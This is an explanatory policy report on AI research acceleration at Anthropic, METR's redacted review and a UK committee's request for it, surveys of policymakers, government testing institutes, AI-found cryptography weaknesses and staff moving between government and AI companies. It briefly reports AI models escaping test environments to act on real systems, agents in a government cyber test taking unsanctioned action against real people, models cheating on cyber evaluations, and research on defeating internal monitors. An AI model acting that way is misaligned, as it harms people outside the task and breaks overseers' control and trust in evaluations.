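Anthropic had already described the speed-up in its August 2026 Risk Report, published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote in the report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

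A factor of two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Readers of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was still below that threshold.

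METR read a private version, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

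| Document | Who could read it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk report, 14 August | Anyone | Significant, but less than twofold |
| Private risk report | Anthropic and METR's team | Just under twofold, plausibly more |
| METR's published assessment, 5 November | Anyone | About twofold, without most of the key evidence |
| METR's unredacted assessment | Anthropic and METR's team | About twofold, with the evidence |

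The public wording accurately described the central estimate of 1.97, which is less than two. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true speed-up was above two. Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not enough for a safety policy to ignore it.

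METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version left out this doubt about whether Anthropic's own safety rules already applied.

METR had found problems in Anthropic's previous risk report too. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk from AI automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) judged the survey too small and too coarse to show much. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which someone who had only the summary could hardly have noticed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since.

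Outside review is also slow. METR's correction of the August wording appeared 12 weeks after the public report. At twice its old rate of progress, Anthropic would have done in that time what used to take about 24 weeks.

By then Anthropic had changed its public position, writing in early November, in the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. However, METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above METR's baseline, 1.9 falls to about 1.6, and Anthropic is still below the threshold.

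Cotra, a well-known AI forecaster, works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She had not seen the unredacted version, so she had to work from the same text as the public.

### The committee's request

On 27 November, Liam Byrne wrote to Anthropic as chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked Pip White, who runs the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, to provide the complete assessment by 4 December or explain each redaction.

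White replied on the day of the deadline and provided neither. In White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusions and says it made all the redactions because the information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made much the same case on social media after METR published its report.

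Byrne replied the same day with *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), in which the committee asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material but does not rule out showing it privately to a committee whose job is scrutiny. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

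On 5 December that deadline was still six days away. White's refusal covered more than publication, so Anthropic may well turn down the second request too. Both of Byrne's letters were requests rather than orders. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

### Would a confidential copy help?

Even people who care only about safety have some reason to accept Anthropic's argument for secrecy. If the redacted passages show which kinds of research produced the gains, publishing them could let competitors skip the failed attempts, which would speed up the whole field. A description of what is holding Anthropic back would help anyone with the same problem. Publishing this information would also fit poorly with Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down.

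But the argument doesn't apply equally to everything METR had to leave out. METR's list of withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A competitor who saw how quickly algorithms were improving would learn that something had worked, but not what. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and its lead was worth a lot of money to it. Because the company gave a single reason for all the redactions, outsiders can't tell which ones protect a method and which protect only that lead.

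Anthropic does not seem to have used its power to hide an unwelcome conclusion, since it let METR publish a higher estimate than the one it had given the public in August. But investors might well welcome the news that a company's technology is improving twice as fast as before, so the publication is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

Because the evidence is secret, everyone else has to trust a small team. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Data on Anthropic's computing power for experiments could test Tadepalli's objection by showing whether the 80% is roughly right or nearly twice too high, but without it, outsiders who disagree with METR can only argue from assumptions.

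Full disclosure might not settle the matter either. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. More readers would probably produce more interpretations. Disclosure would still help a government see whether most experts agreed with "about twice" or only the few who had been given access.

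A confidential copy would give the committee some of that benefit at less risk. The best evidence that this could work is METR's reading of the private risk report. METR saw unpublished figures and respected Anthropic's redactions, but still said publicly that "roughly two" would have been a better description. The committee could similarly keep the data private and publicly answer a few questions, such as whether the hidden evidence supports a figure well above 1.4 and whether computing power for experiments grew faster than before.

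Members of Parliament would need technical advisers to answer those questions, and few people outside the companies have experience with this kind of data. The advisers would also have to form their own view, because simply deferring to METR would add nothing to its assessment. Each new reader makes a leak more likely, and if one legislature gets a copy, others will ask for one. The government's AI Security Institute already tests leading models before release, as a minister repeated on 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), but testing a finished model can't show how quickly the company is developing the next one.

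Those are reasons to limit who reads the report and to agree in advance on what they may publish. They are weaker reasons to refuse altogether, since Anthropic has already trusted METR's team with the same material. Anthropic's own policy proposals also count against refusing. White mentions in the letter that Amodei had just called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a regulator could hardly enforce one without seeing the kind of evidence that Anthropic is keeping from the committee.

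## What policymakers know and believe

Byrne's committee knew enough to ask for METR's evidence, but it's hard to say how typical its members are. The surveys below, of people in or near government, have between 108 and 362 respondents each, far fewer than the 2023 ESPAI. Many of these respondents hold no office.

The only survey limited to sitting legislators is out of date. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, YouGov questioned 108 British MPs for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 44% were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, 27% were more pessimistic and 29% were unsure. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI.

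The survey covered 108 of 650 members, so the margin of error on the 23% is about seven points. The bigger problem is that the figure measures confidence rather than knowledge. An MP who has read a lot about AI may conclude that nobody understands its implications, and so report less confidence than one who has read a single article. Appraise's list of topics includes jobs, fairness and financial scores, but not when human-level AI might arrive. The July 2024 general election also replaced about half of the House.

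### National security officials

The best evidence on dates comes from the United States. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries. A co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute said that her institute had found this group very difficult to reach (quoted in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

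The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people said it would never happen. That same spring, LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, even assuming that it arrives this century. LEAP's definition of AGI was somewhat stricter, but that seems unlikely to explain an 18-year gap. These practitioners evidently don't need researchers to tell them that AGI could come soon.

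The respondents are also an unusual group. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, so a Pentagon budget official who never deals with AI, for example, had little chance of taking part. Of those who answered, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which organized a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

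Respondents disagreed widely about whether AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median probability was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. That median doesn't support Tkeshelashvili's statement at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. Some of the spread may come from the wording, since people could reasonably disagree about whether it covers incidents like those in July and August 2026, when AI models broke out of their test environments and acted on real systems.

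### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran a bigger survey at almost the same time. It recruited by emailing its own members and those of a partner network of foreign policy institutes. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section.

Respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to show what they expected by 2035. More than 80% expected major countries to be closer to having separate AI frameworks than common, enforced ones. They were split on how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, with about 46% leaning towards two or three and 54% towards dozens. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60 on that question.

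In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that one camp expects better AI to keep requiring more computing power and data, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models cheap. The two camps may disagree partly because they mean different things by "frontier". A country that matches 2026's best model in 2035 will have reached the 2026 frontier but might still be behind the best models of 2035.

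Expectations also varied with age. Among respondents aged 65 or older, 32% expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Most serving officials are under 65, but the oldest group made up 41% of the respondents who gave their age. Excluding that group raises the share expecting concentration from a minority of 46% to a majority of about 57%.

The survey reflects the views of advisers better than those of decision-makers, because only about 28 of the 232 people who described their work (12%) were in national government. Most of the others worked in business, universities and think tanks. Among respondents, 73% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39% with AI's technical development. Only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI, but this is mostly the opinion of outsiders and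 doesn't show what officials know.

### Counting what members of Congress say

Public statements are a way to study legislators who haven't answered a survey. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, reports that 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. The anonymous *What Washington says about AGI* used one AI model to collect each member's statements and another to score them. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted members by hand.

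| Count | Who is on the list | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Segerie | Those who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control | 40 |
| *What Washington says about AGI* | Those whose statements take AGI seriously | About 20 |
| NOTUS | Those with enough statements or bills to show a general attitude to AI | 256 |

Segerie writes that the tally has grown from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. Those figures are inconsistent. Doubling at that rate for about 41 months would multiply the tally by about 175, so reaching 40 members would require a starting count of less than a quarter of one member. If the tally grew from four members to 40 in that time, it doubled about once a year. The faster rate may describe only recent growth. Attention has probably risen again since the summer. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*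 (LaCasse, 2026) found members of both parties floating proposals in September amid concern that developers were losing control of their models.

The automated count both includes doubtful cases and misses likely ones. It lists Representative Eric Burlison as taking AGI seriously and illustrates this with his remark that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who dismiss AGI would accept. It leaves out Representative Dusty Johnson. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes him at a House hearing where a colleague asked about losing control of superintelligence. Johnson said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. The count also found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, so their views are unknown.

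Unlike the other two, NOTUS asked members whether it had understood them. It had classed Representative Dave Min as critical of AI because he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with AI's challenges. Min's office replied with a statement that also praised AI's exciting innovation, and NOTUS moved him to "mixed", along with about a dozen other Democrats whose offices had complained. Their opinions probably hadn't changed between the two classifications, but NOTUS had learned that they didn't want to be seen as opponents of AI.

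### A ladder of awareness

Segerie sorts policymakers into four levels:

- Level 0: aware that serious people think AI is a big problem
- Level 1: convinced that AI threatens humanity's existence
- Level 2: actively pushing for safety
- Level 3: pushing for safety even at some cost, or alone

Segerie places the public remarks of the 40 members at Level 0 or 1, and counts about three members of Congress at Level 3. The estimates for policymakers outside Congress come from Segerie's own meetings with them. At least a third of those Segerie has met in international forums had not reached Level 0, and the typical meeting with a senior policymaker also starts below that level.

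Few people have attended as many of these meetings as Segerie, but the essay is weak evidence about policymakers in general. Segerie meets officials whom CeSIA seeks out and who agree to talk, and nobody else checks the classification. An official who has heard the argument and rejected it may find it easier to listen politely than to start a debate. Segerie also runs an organization that does advocacy, concludes that advocacy deserves more of the field's effort, and tells readers to discount the essay for that reason.

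Segerie's count of written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI shows that the share raising loss of control or existential risk depends heavily on the definition used. Only one of the 1,534 submissions (0.1%) contained the word "takeover". A reader had an AI model search for the idea instead of the word, and it found 108 submissions (7%) that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie then reviewed 64 flagged submissions with another model and judged that about nine (0.6% of the total) discussed a truly existential threat.

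Another reader proposed a scale of eight levels that separates private concern from public concern. This is an improvement, since many politicians may worry about AI without saying so. But both scales are built on the assumption that people who are convinced of the danger will move towards action if they care enough, so neither includes people who accept the danger and still want AI development to go faster.

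### Have they not heard, or do they disagree?

Segerie calls the problem a lack of political will but attributes it mainly to a lack of awareness, arguing that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The American practitioners also thought their own community was behind, and one wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still."

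Briefings seem to persuade some lawmakers. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says that the campaign group ControlAI briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and got more than 110 British lawmakers to recognize superintelligence as a national security threat. But signing a statement takes little commitment. An amendment proposed by MPs that would make a minister report on possible AI emergencies, including superintelligence, had 11 co-sponsors, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

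The opposing view is that many officials know the forecasts but act as they do for other reasons. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", so its drafters knew about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. *What Washington says about AGI* names 21 members who take AGI seriously and describes seven of them as worried only or mainly about losing a race with China.

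Congress's history also suggests that ignorance doesn't fully explain its inaction on AI. In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Representative Seth Magaziner told NOTUS that much of this cooperation then "ground to a halt", and he partly blames President Trump's hands-off approach. Cooperation declined even though the members had not forgotten what they had learned. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* points out that Congress has also stalled on privacy and social media, which every member has heard of. If Congress often fails to act on familiar problems, its failure to act on AI is weak evidence of what members believe.

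Money and votes also influence policymakers. Darrell West of Brookings told NOTUS that the AI industry's election spending "obviously affects members of Congress", and Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* reports that some Democrats may fear losing more support in Silicon Valley. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) includes the criticism that politicians use the race with China as a pretext to "unlock" policies such as overriding state laws, and that Congress should judge those policies on their merits.

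Belief is easiest to see when somebody acts on it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to do so. Other cases are harder to interpret:

- Nancy Pelosi told Magaziner in private that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. She is not among the 21 members in the automated count, which could not have picked up a private conversation. She may also have meant AI in general rather than AGI.
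- Representative Tom McClintock wrote to NOTUS that AI could bring a "quantum leap in the quality of life" and that the less government is involved, the better. He may think the dangers are imaginary, or he may think that government would make them worse.
- Representative Bruce Westerman said that maybe "humankind would've been better off if we didn't discover this", but that the race was on and somebody would win it.

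If all three voted against a pause in AI development, the record would show three identical votes.

### Questions that would tell them apart

In simplified form, a legislator who thinks only about consequences supports a pause if

*p* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *h* is the harm that a pause would then prevent, and *c* is the cost of pausing, including any ground lost to China. Let *h* be 100. A member who puts *p* at 2% and *c* at 5 votes no, because 2 is less than 5. Another who puts *p* at 30% and *c* at 40 also votes no. A briefing that raised the first member's *p* to 30% would change that vote, but the second member already believes everything in the briefing.

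A survey could separate such people by asking what they have heard, what they believe, and what they would do if they were sure the worrying forecasts were right. For members who vote against a pause, the answers might look like this:

| Reason for voting no | Has heard the forecasts | Believes them | Would privately back a pause if sure they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No | No view yet | Yes or no |
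| Disbelief | Yes | No | Yes or no |
| Different priorities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last question is the most useful for anyone planning a briefing. If an unaware member answers no, more information about the forecasts probably won't change that member's vote.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than the one they considered acceptable, nine put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk in a lower range. The institute's headline figure of 61% "at or above" the acceptable level includes the nine, whose exact estimates could be above or below their limits.

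The 22 respondents may know the forecasts well and still think the risk is worth taking. Neither ignorance nor a greater tolerance for risk can explain why the other 25 would fail to act. They may lack the power to change policy, or think no available policy would help. Another quarter of all respondents said they were too uncertain to name a limit, so even experienced practitioners may not have decided how to weigh the risk.

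Serving legislators might not answer honestly if they feared a leak. Pollsters have an old technique for this, in which each member privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin toss, but if 65% say yes, about 30% would truthfully say yes, because (2 × 65%) − 100% = 30%. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way for 100 members and about nine for 400.

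## Testing institutes, briefings and staff who move into government

A policymaker's interest in AI can change within months. In mid-2026, when Andy Burnham was about to become British prime minister, AI was not one of his priorities, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

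*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, records that two days earlier he had asked Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research. The directors of the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also briefed him in a letter dated 29 November. But he may instead have changed his mind because of a cyberattack, apparently helped by AI, that had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before.

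### How the institutes get models

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a similar conversation in Downing Street in 2023, when Altman, Amodei and Hassabis told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled that the pace "was surprising even to them". He announced the institute that November.

Companies give AISI their models voluntarily, often before release. AISI's tests cover cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it tested over 30 leading models between November 2023 and December 2025. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was among "only a handful of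 organisations" to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. Companies may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). These versions help testers learn what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, because refusals show only how well the safeguards work.

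CAISI is harder to judge from outside. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test the three companies' models in classified environments, so it can presumably publish less. Some of its public results come from joint work with AISI. In late 2024 the two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 they found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

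AISI's share of public money is also unclear. The 2026 Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. AISI can expect only part of this money.

### What AISI's tests have found

AISI's best-known trend is in the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI found this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and progress was even faster with the strongest models released since then. Doubling every five months multiplies the length by 5.3 over a year, compared with 2.8 for doubling every eight months.

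These figures depend on how AISI runs the tests. Its own research, listed on the AISI blog, found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. An agent that reaches the limit halfway through a long attack fails, as does one that couldn't begin. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

A less well-known result may be more useful to a minister. In 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So if a new closed model is dangerously good at hacking, the government has perhaps half a year to strengthen its defences before criminals can download a similar model that no company can switch off.

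Until the end of 2025, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with the companies. It then published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of the trends. In April 2026, it published an evaluation showing that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the Mythos test drew interest from other countries. That same month, two British ministers warned companies that AI could now do hacking work that once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*).

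Parliament had more trouble getting access to AISI. The Business and Trade Committee, which later asked Anthropic for METR's evidence, requested a meeting with the institute in July 2026. In a letter of 7 September, it complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). Ministers can ask AISI for a briefing because it is part of the government, but the MPs responsible for scrutinizing those ministers have to wait for a meeting.

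In its letter to Prime Minister Burnham, AISI wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes Burnham reading that sentence to the committee, including the caveat. Caveats are often lost before advice reaches a politician's speech, so this counts in favour of AISI advising the prime minister directly.

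On AI R&D acceleration, though, AISI cited the companies' own figures. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports one of them, that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. This figure measures how much the agents were used rather than how much research they got done. It would double if a company doubled its agents' usage by having them repeat failed experiments.

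### Access that companies can withdraw

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective but points out that it relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It reversed this request in October, and AISI regained access after 17 days.

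Seventeen days is significant because a company may have a finished model for only a few months before releasing it, and testers usually get only part of that time. Earlier, the Trump administration had decided to cut off access to Fable, which according to Manthorpe caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. British access therefore depends on the goodwill of both the American government and the companies.

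A public refusal can at least cause political trouble. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey questioned Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Refusals can also be informative, because a company with a harmless model has good reason to let testers see it. If one company refuses while its competitors cooperate, the testers can suspect that it has something to hide. The White House's request weakened that inference by giving every company an innocent explanation for refusing.

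The inference fails completely if the testers don't know that the model exists. A company might use a model for its own research for months, and an agreement to test models before release sets no obvious deadline for telling the testers about it. In a parliamentary question of 30 November, the MP David Reed referred to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The government answered that AISI tests the most capable models "prior to their deployment". It is unclear from this answer when, or whether, AISI would see the model if Anthropic never releases it.

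AISI has some view of what happens inside the companies. In July 2026 it published early lessons from trying to defeat frontier companies' internal monitors. That work can show whether a company would notice its AI misbehaving, but not how capable its newest model is. METR's access to four companies' internal models in the spring went further, but it was also voluntary.

Companies may also have legitimate reasons to be careful about who tests their models. In 2026, during a routine cyber test at AISI, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident itself and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized attack. On 1 October it described new security measures and acknowledged that work remained. A law that required companies to give testers their most dangerous models would therefore need to set security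 standards for the testers too.

Ministers have not committed to such a law. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not propose such a law.

### The cryptography briefings

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) says the companies reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials "on what to disclose and when". The public learned about them in stages.

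| Date | Who spoke | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | A separate theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards |
| 2 December | Three US agencies | AI companies had made discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, but there was no immediate and widespread threat |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) alone | There was a "significant threat", and owners of national security systems should speed up their move to new encryption immediately |
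| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | They were the companies, and the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics |

AIAIAI.FYI's *NSA, CISA and ONCD say AI firms disclosed crypto findings* (2026) reports that the three agencies were the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They want organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

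The companies have not said which algorithms are affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that the companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders can't check whether the companies acted "promptly".

Outside cryptographers could judge only the result that Anthropic had published. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) cites the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group, which found that the published attack needs far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. But the companies say the secret weaknesses are unrelated to that attack, so the public can rely only on what the companies and the government say about them.

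The two official notices of 2 December may conflict less than they seemed to, although Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. A threat can be significant without being immediate, especially to a spy agency that must keep secrets for decades. The passages quoted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) also suggest that the NSA was describing the combined threat from the discoveries and quantum computers, rather than the discoveries alone.

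The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for this situation. An organisation is already too late to protect all of its data if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and *z* is the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. A defence ministry with 25-year secrets and a five-year replacement programme should start now unless it is sure that the old encryption will last at least 30 more years. An online shop that needs two years to switch, and whose payment data is worthless after a few weeks, is in trouble only if the break comes within about two years.

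The companies and the government presumably have a better idea of *z* than anyone else, but they have not published an estimate. The ministry hardly needs one, because it should move quickly on almost any plausible figure, but an estimate would help the shop. The shop's best clue is that Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Switching takes money and effort, so this change is better evidence for outsiders than a general assurance that there is no immediate threat.

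The briefings seem to have worked as a way of informing the government. Officials learned of the weaknesses before the public did, and the NSA has cryptographers who can check the mathematics and tell people what to do. But conditions were unusually favourable. The companies gained from a quick repair because their own systems rely on the affected cryptography, and reporting the problem did not obviously invite limits on their research. Disclosing how much AI speeds up research, as in the dispute over METR's redacted evidence, brings a company no such benefit and could invite regulation.

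### People who move into government

Governments can also hire people who already know how to interpret this information. Between October 2023 and February 2024, AISI took on 23 researchers and recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May 2024 it had over 30 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (AISI). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector.

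Some of them have worked closely with the prime minister. Jade Leung became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024 and later advised Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, on AI. In September 2026 the government made Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). A worrying test result may now reach the centre of government through only one or two people. In an interview with The Star, Leung expressed concern that governments respond slowly compared with how fast the technology moves.

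Hiring from AI companies helps a government interpret evidence more than it helps it get inside information, because the inside facts that recruits bring soon go out of date. Somebody who left DeepMind for AISI in early 2024 would have known what DeepMind was planning that spring, but would have learned nothing there about the models of 2026. Recruits' judgement stays useful for longer. They know which results would surprise a developer, which benchmarks are easy to game and what to ask when a company declines to share something.

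Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to the government for a fixed period, bring more recent information but create a stronger conflict of interest. An engineer on a year's loan from an AI company may know about its unreleased models, but she may hesitate to recommend delaying one because she expects to return to the company. Fellowships paid for by a foundation avoid that problem, although the foundation may have its own views on AI policy.

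The number of recruits or fellows doesn't show how much officials learn from them. A fellowship programme with more good applicants than places could measure this with a randomized test like the one for briefings. It would choose fellows from the finalists by lot, then compare the offices that got a fellow with those that missed out.

### People who leave for the companies

People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic that the Commons science committee describes as "a global lobbying role", and he intended to stay on as ARIA's chair. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September that this "creates a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

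Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before it let Clifford keep the ARIA post, and how it would prevent any transfer of commercially valuable information to Anthropic, "intentional or otherwise". She also asked whether any conflict of interest would be too serious to resolve by having Clifford step aside from particular decisions.

Recusal works well for a single decision. If Anthropic applied to ARIA for a grant, Clifford could leave the room while the board discussed it. It works less well for what a chair learns over time. A chair who has read two years of proposals knows which ideas the agency's experts found promising and which they rejected, and he can't forget this at his other job. According to Onwurah, much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who stepped aside from everything that might interest Anthropic could have little left to do.

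Such appointments could also benefit both sides. Clifford knows how ministers make decisions and what they find hard to understand, which could help Anthropic explain its research to them. An ARIA chair who knows what a frontier company is working on might steer public money away from problems the company is about to solve. Both benefits depend on the knowledge that Onwurah wants to protect.

Sunak is a similar case. He set up AISI after meeting Amodei and the heads of two other companies, and has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies whose goodwill the institute depends on. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had made numerous decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors as prime minister. This doesn't show he acted improperly, since he announced the institute years before he took the job. But a serving minister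 who hopes for a similar post has a reason not to annoy the companies, and no disclosure form would reveal that hope.

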